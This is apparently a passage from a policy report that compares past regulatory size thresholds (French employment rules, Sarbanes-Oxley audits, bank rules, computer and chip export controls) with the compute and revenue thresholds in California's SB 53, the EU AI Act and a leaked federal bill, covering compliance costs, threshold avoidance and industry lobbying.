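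The cement study gives a rough idea of how expensive AI duties would have to be to affect entry. At the prices assumed earlier, duties would have to cost about $31 million per model to raise the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations by 22 percent, and about $3 million for a run of 10^25. These figures exclude salaries, data and failed experiments. Including them would make the same duties a smaller share of the total cost.

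Ryan's result also suggests that official estimates may understate compliance costs. Suppose officials expect AI duties to cost $5 million per model, but delays and uncertainty raise the actual cost to $20 million. That would add 14 percent to the cost of a training run at California's threshold and more than double the cost of one at the EU's. Small developers face a greater risk in the EU because its threshold has no revenue test like California's.

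AI is also highly concentrated already, because training a leading model takes so much compute. Three companies trained more than half of the models on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Compliance costs can drive out fewer competitors where training costs already keep most of them out. Growing training budgets also make the effect of a threshold harder to measure, since they could increase concentration even without the law.

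Exempting small developers saves them money but does not prevent every effect found in the older cases. Websites chose Google over its rivals even though the GDPR applied to all of them, perhaps because a large supplier seemed safer. A bank choosing an AI model might likewise prefer a developer that must publish a safety framework over an exempt one, so small developers could lose customers because of the exemption. This is an inference from a different industry, and some customers may prefer an exempt developer because its models are cheaper or less restricted.

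Investors might also hold back because of the duties a start-up will face if it succeeds. Under SB 53 this effect should be small, because duties costing $5 million would take 1 percent of a company's revenue when it reached the $500 million threshold. The effect could be larger if investors do not know what the law will require by then, since uncertainty was one of the explanations for the fall in European deals after the GDPR.

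The study of apps is most relevant to the EU's lowest threshold. If the paperwork required at 10^23 operations cost $50,000, it would add more than a third to the $140,000 cost of training. Many small developers can afford to train a model of this size. If successful models are as hard to predict as successful apps, the extra cost would deter some models that would have been valuable.

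## Past size thresholds: firms below the line and dangers missed

The GDPR covers firms of every size, but some older regulations, like the main AI laws, apply only above a numerical threshold. Economists have closely studied French labour law, which adds duties at 50 employees, and American audit rules, which apply to companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares. American bank regulation and export controls on computers also have thresholds, which governments have had to revise as banks and computers changed.

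### France's 50-employee threshold

A French company takes on a long list of duties when it reaches 50 employees. It must set up a works council to represent staff, form a health and safety committee, share profits with employees and send the authorities detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once also becomes more expensive.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated the cost of these duties from the tax records of French firms between 1995 and 2007. The number of firms falls sharply between 49 and 50 employees. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number the next year, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52.

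To get from this cluster to a cost, Garicano and colleagues relied on a regularity that economists find in most countries. The number of firms with n employees is roughly proportional to n^−β, which makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. In French manufacturing β is about 1.8, so there are about 3.5 times as many firms of one size as of twice that size. The duties disturb this line by creating a bulge just below 50 employees and a gap just above. If they imposed only a fixed cost, the line would return to its old level after the gap. If they added to the cost of each worker, every larger firm would employ fewer people, and the rest of the line would be lower. The data show a lower line, and the size of the drop gives the cost:

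T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

T is the number of firms at each size beyond the gap, as a share of the number predicted by extending the line for firms with fewer than 50 workers. τ is the cost of a worker with the duties divided by the cost without them. θ describes how output grows with the workforce. Under the main assumption of θ = 0.8, a firm that doubles its staff produces about 1.74 times as much. The estimate of τ is 1.023, so the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. The formula then gives T = 1.023^−4, or about 0.91, which means 9 percent fewer firms at each larger size. With θ = 0.5, the same 9 percent shortfall implies that the duties cost as much as a 5.9 percent tax. The estimated cost therefore depends heavily on the value assumed for θ, which cannot be determined from the firm counts.

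The gap ran from 50 to 58 employees, so a firm crossed the threshold only if it could expect to reach about 59. This matches the earlier economic model, in which AI developers slightly above a threshold shrink to avoid it but much larger ones do not.

Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, assuming French wages adjust only partly to the duties, or 1.3 percent if they adjust fully. Hardly any of this comes from firms staying small. When wages adjust fully, having too many workers in small firms and too few in large ones costs 0.02 percent of GDP, and the rest is the cost of compliance. When wages adjust only partly, firms cannot fully offset the duties by paying less, so they hire fewer people, and about 140,000 jobs are lost. The estimates leave out wider benefits, such as savings in public health care if the safety committees prevent accidents.

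In *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, Gourio and Roys treat the duties as a one-off cost of first reaching 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax. Garicano and colleagues doubt that a one-off cost alone could explain the cluster of firms at 49. Firms that had passed 50 in the previous five years would already have paid any such cost, yet they also clustered there.

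### Forty-nine employees on paper

The tax records contain each firm's declared number of employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked those numbers against payroll records, which list every employee for whom a firm pays social security contributions. Firms can be fined heavily for errors in payroll records, while a wrong headcount on a tax return brings no tax penalty. When they recalculated each firm's size from its payroll, using the same definition as the tax return, the cluster at 49 disappeared.

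Many firms of every size declare the wrong number of employees, partly through carelessness. But the share declaring too few jumps from about 50 percent to 70 percent at the threshold. Understating by one employee becomes more common among firms that actually have 50, understating by two among firms that have 51, and so on, and random errors would not produce this pattern of understating by just enough to reach 49.

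A firm's declared size also seems to determine whether it obeys the law. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council rises from about 25 to 60 percent when declared size passes 49, but barely changes when actual size passes 49. Profit-sharing follows the same pattern. A union looking for firms without a council can see only the declared size, and inspectors rarely compare it with the payroll. Firms that understated their size kept growing about as fast as similar firms that did not.

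Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu conclude in the longer paper behind this work, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), that the duties may cost the economy less than studies assuming full compliance had found. Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting but thought it could not be a major factor. They pointed out that the state employed 2,190 inspectors and that investment per worker rose near the threshold. They added that payroll data gave similar cost estimates, because those estimates depend mainly on the lower line among larger firms and not on the cluster.

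The last argument is the strongest, because misreporting at 49 employees cannot explain a shortage of firms with 500. The investment figures are less convincing, because a firm with 52 workers that declares 49 will appear to invest more per worker. The payroll evidence shows that most of the visible cluster is misreporting, but not whether the duties make large firms smaller.

An AI developer near a compute threshold could likewise report a lower number instead of training a smaller model. Honest estimates of a model's compute can differ by a factor of two, which gives a developer far more room than a French firm needs to report 49 employees instead of 52. A cluster of reported figures just below the threshold would be weak evidence that a law had led developers to train smaller models.

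### Audits of small American companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their companies' safeguards against error and fraud, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the section for companies whose public float, the market value of shares held by outsiders, was below $75 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's check.

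*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev 2010) used the postponement as a natural experiment, since companies slightly above and slightly below $75 million should otherwise be much alike. According to *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, Iliev's main finding was that compliance raised audit fees by 86 percent in 2004, or about $528,000 for an average company in the sample, which had a market value of around $135 million. Iliev also found that companies reported their earnings more conservatively, but that compliance reduced the market value of small firms on balance.

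Later estimates of the extra cost are lower:

| Study | Companies compared | Increase in audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| Iliev | Just above and below $75 million, 2004 | 86% |
| McCallen and colleagues | Public float of $25 million to $125 million, 2004–2015 | 50% |
| GAO | Companies that lost their exemption, 2019–2023 | 13% (median) |

These figures are an imperfect measure of how costs fell over time. Iliev's figure includes start-up costs from a time when few auditors knew the new rules, and the audit regulator relaxed its requirements in 2007. Jenny McCallen and colleagues reported on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the extra fees shrank in 2009 and 2010 but returned to nearly their early level from 2011, after regulators began examining this work more closely in 2010. The last figure comes from the US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), which used a sample of 96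 companies that may not represent the rest. Their median increase of $219,000 suggests that they were already paying much more for audits than Iliev's companies were.

The early figure may be more relevant for AI, because developers and auditors are only now learning how to comply. A company deciding whether to cross a new threshold faces the start-up cost of complying, whatever the duties cost ten years later.

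### Staying under $75 million

Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, tested whether companies tried to keep their exemption. They compared exempt companies with slightly larger ones that the rule already covered. The covered companies had little to gain from dropping below $75 million, because they could become exempt only if their revenue and public float both stayed below $25 million for two years. Gao and colleagues then checked whether the difference between the two groups had changed since 1999–2001, before the law existed.

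After the first postponement in 2003, exempt companies became 8.5 percentage points more likely to remain below the $75 million threshold the following year. Across the whole sample, 77 percent of companies were below it. The exempt companies invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. These changes were weaker among companies far below the threshold, as expected if the threshold caused them.

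Some of the response was only timing. The SEC's test used the share price on the last business day of a company's second fiscal quarter. Exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings in that quarter, which would push the price down. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* (Nondorf, Singer and You) also found that companies near the threshold temporarily lowered their market value in the quarters when it was measured.

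The evidence that the threshold reduced real investment is less persuasive than the evidence that companies managed their share price around the test date. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study by Albuquerque and Zhu in which investment fell by similar amounts at companies above and below the $75 million threshold, as part of a decline that began in 1999 or earlier.

California's revenue test is harder to manipulate in this way because it covers a whole calendar year. A company could still delay signing a contract from December to January, but releasing bad news in June would not remove the year's sales from the total.

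### What the exemption missed

The scandals behind the law happened at very large companies, so a size threshold covered the kind of firm that had done the most damage. But accounting errors are also common among small companies. GAO found in 2013 that exempt companies generally corrected their published accounts at a higher rate than covered ones. In its 2025 sample of 100 corrections, 41 of the 56 exempt companies (73 percent) reported ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 26 of the 44 covered ones (59 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance because the samples are small.

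Small companies may also have worse accounts whatever the rules. To address this, McCallen and colleagues compared only companies near the threshold, and found no evidence that the auditor's check made accounts more reliable. This suggests that extending the audit duty slightly below $75 million would have added costs without catching many more errors. The result does not apply to large companies, whose failures cost investors far more.

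The threshold has stayed at $75 million for more than twenty years, so inflation has brought companies that are smaller in real terms above it. Instead of raising it, governments have added exemptions. Since 2012, newly listed companies with revenue below a limit, now $1.235 billion, have been exempt for up to five years. Since 2020, companies with less than $100 million in revenue have been exempt unless their public float is at least $700 million. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger change. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, writes that under it about 81 percent of the American companies in the SEC's analysis would not need the auditor's check.

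### Banks and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed stricter rules on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They had to pass yearly stress tests, hold more cash or assets they could sell easily, and plan for their own orderly closure. Some banks stayed below the threshold to avoid these rules. New York Community Bancorp, for example, kept its assets just under $50 billion for several years, then in 2015 proposed a merger that would have taken it well above that level. One case doesn't show how common this was, but it fits the French pattern, in which crossing the threshold is worthwhile only for firms that expect to end up well above it.

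In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to regulate banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve relaxed many of its rules for these banks in 2019. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, then tripled in size in two years. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day. It had about $209 billion in assets on its latest accounts, which was below the main threshold, but its failure still endangered the wider system, and regulators guaranteed all its deposits to stop the panic from spreading.

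The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr, blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and to act on them, and that the looser rules had made both failures more likely. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. It would have had to correct the shortfall or explain it to regulators before the run.

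Randal Quarles, who oversaw the 2019 changes, rejected the claim that they had contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. Defenders of the higher threshold point out that supervisors already had the power to intervene and had 31 unresolved warnings against the bank. The 2022 stress test assumed low interest rates, so passing it would not have shown that the bank could survive high ones. No ordinary cash reserve is meant to cover the loss of a quarter of deposits in one day.

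The higher threshold probably removed a chance to catch the problem early, but nobody can show that the old one would have saved the bank. Likewise, nobody will be able to show that a lower threshold would have prevented a particular AI incident. Bringing a developer under the law helps only if the required tests cover the right danger and regulators act on the results.

Regulators assess the largest international banks on several measures instead of one. The Basel Committee, which sets global banking standards, averages a bank's scores in five categories: size, connections to other banks, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border activity. Each score is the bank's share of a worldwide total, in hundredths of a percent. Extra capital requirements begin at an average of 130. A bank with 2 percent of the total in every category averages 200, while one with 2 percent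 in size and nothing elsewhere averages 40.

This score distinguishes a large, simple bank from an equally large one whose failure would spread. It would not have flagged Silicon Valley Bank, which was small by world standards and mostly domestic. Banks can also lower their scores by shrinking temporarily before the year-end measurement, and in 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year to prevent this. A score for AI models based on compute, users and test results would face both problems. It could rank the leading models more sensibly than compute alone but still miss a small model with one dangerous ability.

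### Computers and chips

Export controls on computers are the closest precedent for compute thresholds, because they also count operations, though per second instead of in total. In the 1990s the United States required a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, partly because such machines could help design nuclear weapons. In 1996 the limit for military buyers was 2 billion theoretical operations a second. Within a few years ordinary machines were approaching that limit, and in 1999 Apple used the controls to advertise its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer.

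The government raised the limits five times between 1999 and 2002, when they reached 190,000. That was a 95-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every eleven months. In 2006 it replaced the measure. A buyer could also link several permitted computers to build a system above the limit, much as a developer can now combine models that are each below a threshold.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered a chip only if it had a performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a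 second. It later sold the H800, a similarly modified version of its next chip. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later the government dropped the data-exchange condition and began to restrict chips by performance and by performance per unit of area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a performance score of 2,368, below one of the new limits of 2,400. In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too.

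The A800 shows that when a rule applies only if two conditions are met, a company can avoid it by failing whichever is easier to fail. SB 53's main duties also depend on two conditions, revenue and compute. A large developer cannot easily give up revenue, so it would be easier to avoid those duties by keeping its models below the compute threshold.

### How the thresholds compare

| Threshold | How firms responded | How the rule changed | Was the danger above the threshold? |
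|---|---|---|---|
| France, 50 employees | Many declared 49, with little visible effect on growth | The number stayed at 50 | Not applicable, since the duties mainly protect staff |
| US audits, $75 million | 8.5 points more likely to stay below | The number stayed, but exemptions grew | The largest frauds were, many errors were not |
| US banks, $50 billion | At least one bank held back for years | Raised to $250 billion in 2018 | Not in the case of Silicon Valley Bank |
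| US computer exports | Ordinary machines reached the limits | Raised five times from 1999 to 2002 | Partly, since buyers could link smaller machines |
| US chip exports | New chips just below the limits within about a month | Tightened after one year | Not entirely, since permitted chips trained strong models |

Firms responded most where it was easy to do so. A firm loses almost nothing by declaring fewer employees, and Nvidia could slow one part of a chip without losing its customers. Firms lose more by giving up real growth, and the evidence that they do this in France and among small American companies is weaker. AI developers also have easy options, such as choosing a favourable way of counting operations or moving work from training to inference.

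Most of the changes loosened the rules. Congress raised the bank threshold, the SEC widened the audit exemption and the government let computer exports grow with the market. Only the chip controls became stricter, and a government agency could rewrite that rule on its own to close a gap that Nvidia had used openly. These few well-known cases aren't a representative sample. But a compute threshold may need to fall as training becomes more efficient, and lowering it puts new duties on firms, which will object. The European Commission can lower its threshold without a new law, but California's legislature would have to pass one.

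The computer limits also rose because fast machines had become too common to control, which had little to do with safety. A machine capable of 2,000 million operations a second was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as in 1996, but by 2002 anyone could buy one in a shop. Regulators may one day raise AI thresholds for the same reason, even if the models they exempt are as dangerous as before.

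## The AI industry so far: compliance costs, rivals and lobbying

Nobody has yet been able to measure the multi-year effects of AI laws with compute thresholds, so the evidence for now comes from legislative records, companies' statements and lobbying disputes.

### Which developers the laws cover

SB 53 does not require developers to register, so outsiders have to infer which ones it covers from their compute and revenue. The table shows the results for several companies, based on the compute estimates given earlier.

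| Developer | SB 53's main duties | EU duties for systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Almost certainly, unless all its models are below 10^26 | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI, Google | Very probably, though neither publishes compute figures for its newest models | Almost certainly |
| xAI | Very probably. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the revenue of its sister company X counts too | Almost certainly |
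| Meta | Only if a model newer than Llama 3.1 405B exceeded 10^26 | Yes, though models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot | No, if their largest models took about 5 × 10^24 | No, unless the Commission designates a model |

Another clue is the EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act's duties. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. But some signatories are small firms that have never trained a model near 10^25 operations, and Meta is still bound by the law.

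A developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but has revenue of $500 million or less has only SB 53's lighter duties. Its report on each new model must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A model card containing these facts is enough. The report does not have to say whether the developer tested the model for help with weapons.

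None of the developers in the table clearly belongs to this middle group. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so the group's members are likely to be start-ups with rich investors and few customers. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 percent a year, the same run will cost about $42 million in three years, and more small companies will be able to afford it.

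### Why SB 53 gained a revenue threshold

In early July 2025, California's SB 53 had only a compute threshold. Senator Wiener then agreed to add a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The figure came from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July.

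The committee also cited the view in the California expert report that compute alone is an imperfect guide. But adding a second condition still leaves out dangerous models trained with less compute.

By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month lists the increase among several changes meant to answer opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed the independent audits planned from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three other business groups would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

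Two less prominent changes mattered more in 2026, one of which narrowed the range of models covered. The July version covered every general-purpose model from a developer that had trained at least one above 10^26, while the September version covered only the models that were themselves above it. Under the July wording, Anthropic's smaller Claude models would have been covered as long as the company had trained one model above that threshold.

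The July version also treated a loss of control as a reportable incident if it damaged property or cost somebody money. The final law requires death or injury. OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the July text if the attack caused a financial loss. Both gaps came largely from late amendments, and legislators could close them without changing the 10^26 threshold.

### What compliance costs

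The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Together these would add 5 to 9 percent to the system's cost. A supporting study estimated that setting up a quality-management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, which it calculated by multiplying the hours each task would take by an hourly wage.

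These estimates cover AI used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. EU negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the estimates do not apply to the compute threshold. The estimates do suggest that the cost of compliance depends heavily on whether a firm already has suitable procedures.

In California, the committee justified the revenue threshold by the burden on start-ups without putting a dollar figure on that burden. The duties it lists do show which costs are likely to be fixed:

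| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | How often | What the cost depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed at least yearly | Mostly fixed |
| Anonymous channel for employees' warnings | Large frontier developers | Permanent, with monthly updates to whoever reports | Partly fixed |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Number and variety of models |
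| Report on a model | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially changed model | Number of releases |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Number of incidents |

If a large developer needed ten full-time staff for this work, at $400,000 each including overheads, it would spend $4 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and about 3 percent of the cost of one training run of 10^26 operations. A smaller frontier developer might need one employee for two weeks per model, which would cost about $15,000. These staffing figures are invented, but even if the smaller developer needed ten times as much staff time, its lighter duties would cost only about $150,000 per model.

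Large developers were also already doing much of the work that SB 53 requires. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. If so, complying costs these companies less than building a safety framework from scratch. The law may also improve their safety less, since it mainly makes their existing promises enforceable.

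Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, broadly approves of the law in *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. It worries that companies will file quarterly risk summaries even when nothing has changed, and that five or ten more states will each adopt their own definitions. The second worry has eased for now, because New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds and a company can reuse much of its paperwork in all three states.

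Security measures may cost far more than paperwork. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that stronger protections for training and testing its models caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required "substantial engineering work" and a meaningful amount of compute. OpenAI adopted these measures itself. If California makes them compulsory, as OpenAI has asked, their cost will become a compliance cost, and companies that have not yet built them will face the largest increase.

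### Signs that developers avoid the thresholds

The economic models predict that some developers will train AI models just below a threshold. At first sight, this seems to have happened in Europe, because eight of the twelve recent AI models compared earlier were trained with between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations, below the EU's threshold.

These models are so far below the threshold that their developers were unlikely to be avoiding the duties. A developer could train with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and still be exempt, so stopping at half the threshold gives up capability without saving anything more on compliance. A limited supply of chips better explains the Chinese models in the group, and more efficient training methods made it possible to build strong models with that amount of compute. The estimates are rough, though, so some of the true figures may be close to the threshold.

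The Claude models below California's threshold raise a similar question. Anthropic attributes their lower training compute to better algorithms, and it had little legal reason to limit compute. If it has one model above 10^26 operations, keeping the others below that level spares it only some of the duties that apply to each model. Anthropic already publishes detailed reports on its models and is campaigning to lower the threshold. Any developer also has a commercial reason to prefer smaller models, because they are cheaper to run.

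Companies can also leave a market or delay a release. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint concerned data-protection law, which has no compute threshold. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in 2026 until stronger security controls were in place, because the model had reached one of the company's own safety thresholds. Neither case is good evidence that compute thresholds drive companies away or slow them down.

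### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). It would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing their threshold of 10^26 with a national one of 10^25.

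David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the draft the next day. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than small firms and independent developers. He also pointed out that leading models take about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

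Anthropic says that the lower threshold would apply to large developers' models and would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals. The bill's wording matters more than either side's description of it, because a size exemption makes much more difference to a small developer than whether the compute threshold is 10^25 or 10^26. Without an exemption, the hypothetical compliance cost of $4 million a year would add 29 percent to the cost of a start-up's $14 million training run at 10^25. With California's revenue threshold, the same start-up would pay nothing towards the heavier duties.

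Sacks's comparison with the frontier is partly right, since unpublished training runs may well have exceeded 10^27 operations. But if most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, many leading models exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold meant to cover them would have to be far below 10^27.

His prediction that the bill would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley depends on whether Congress would update the threshold and how the bill treats companies that adapt somebody else's model. If chips keep improving at the present rate, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost less than $2 million in five years, which many start-ups can afford. A start-up that fine-tuned a large open-weight model could come under the law almost immediately if it had to count the original developer's compute as its own. The EU avoids this by counting only the compute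 used to adapt the model.

Lowering the threshold now would probably add many more models than companies. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that 53 models will be between 10^25 and 10^26 by the end of 2026, but only 12 developers had trained a model above 10^25 by mid-2025.

### Too strict or too weak?

Safety advocates criticised the same draft for asking too little of developers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators to assess developers, and both would override state laws on frontier AI. They differ in how much they let the government do:

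- Evaluators would certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for them.
- To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'.
- The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
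- The Commerce Department could never set its own standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress.

Hashim does say that the draft's provisions on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. If he is right, even a small firm could afford an audit, which makes Sacks's concern about costs less serious, but the audits would do little for safety. Strict audits would do more for safety but would be harder for small firms to afford. A size exemption is the obvious way to require strict audits without burdening start-ups.

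Anthropic has promised to change its draft bill, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes a more detailed statement from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Anthropic wants to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a laboratory can shut down its models. It took the draft's definition of catastrophic risk from California law, and Cimino conceded that it was probably time to reconsider that definition too. A broader definition could make more incidents reportable.

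Cimino defended the court procedure as a safeguard against abuse of a substantial power, but agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses that power. Mowshowitz replied that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company had published a framework calling for governments to be able to block dangerous AI, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court.

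Sacks argues that Anthropic would gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, whereas Hashim and Mowshowitz think it wants protection from government regulation. A weak national law that overrides stronger state laws would benefit every large developer, including Anthropic's main competitors, without keeping anyone out of the market.

### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, then in August 2026 asked the state to strengthen it. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that an expert suspects the request would also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, says large companies may already have the systems and money to adjust, while their competitors may not.

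The charge is plausible if the new rules apply to every frontier developer. The monitoring OpenAI asked for requires engineers and compute, and the cost would burden a start-up that had just trained its first model above 10^26 operations far more than it would burden OpenAI. If the rules applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, they would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals, most of which can afford to comply.

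OpenAI had other reasons to change its mind. After the Hugging Face break-in, supporting regulation could reassure officials and investors. The company had also begun paying for stronger safeguards, so a legal requirement would stop competitors from saving money by skipping them. That last motive is self-interested, but the requirement would improve safety if competitors were taking fewer precautions.

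The large developers are divided in their lobbying. Massachusetts senators have proposed requiring big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, while Illinois requires an audit once a year. Anthropic is on the opposite side of the Massachusetts proposal from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. If frequent evaluations were mainly a way to keep out small firms, all three companies would have reason to support them.

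Anthropic has also supported exemptions for small firms. It praised SB 53 for sparing start-ups, and its own 2025 proposal had included a revenue threshold of $100 million. That threshold would have covered more of Anthropic's smaller rivals than California's $500 million, but would still have exempted new companies. This counts against the idea that Anthropic wants to keep newcomers out, though less so if the federal bill turns out to lack a similar exemption.

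### Concentration and spending on safety

The market for frontier models was already concentrated before these laws applied, so compliance costs cannot explain that concentration. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included 19 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and 14 from nine other developers. Even if the models in each group were divided equally among its developers, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index based on the number of models would be about 1,300.

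Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection say the high cost of developing AI favors established companies. These companies also have experienced researchers, data from their users and, in some cases, their own chips. To measure how much regulation adds to these advantages, researchers would have to isolate its effect.

Researchers could estimate the effect of SB 53's heavier duties by comparing developers just above and just below $500 million in revenue, before and after the law took effect. Both groups need similar amounts of compute and talent, but only the larger developers have those duties. However, very few companies are close to that threshold. Comparing Europe with the United States would include more companies, but most leading developers sell in both places and probably use the same safety procedures everywhere.

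The same comparison could show whether the law changes spending on safety. OpenAI's account of its security costs and Anthropic's account of its existing practices suggest that covered companies spend money on precautions, but not that the law caused them to. Without matching figures from exempt developers, we also can't tell which group spends more. Because SB 53 uses the previous year's revenue, a growing company knows months in advance that its heavier duties will begin in January. If it hires safety staff before then, a researcher who compared only December with January would underestimate the law's effect.
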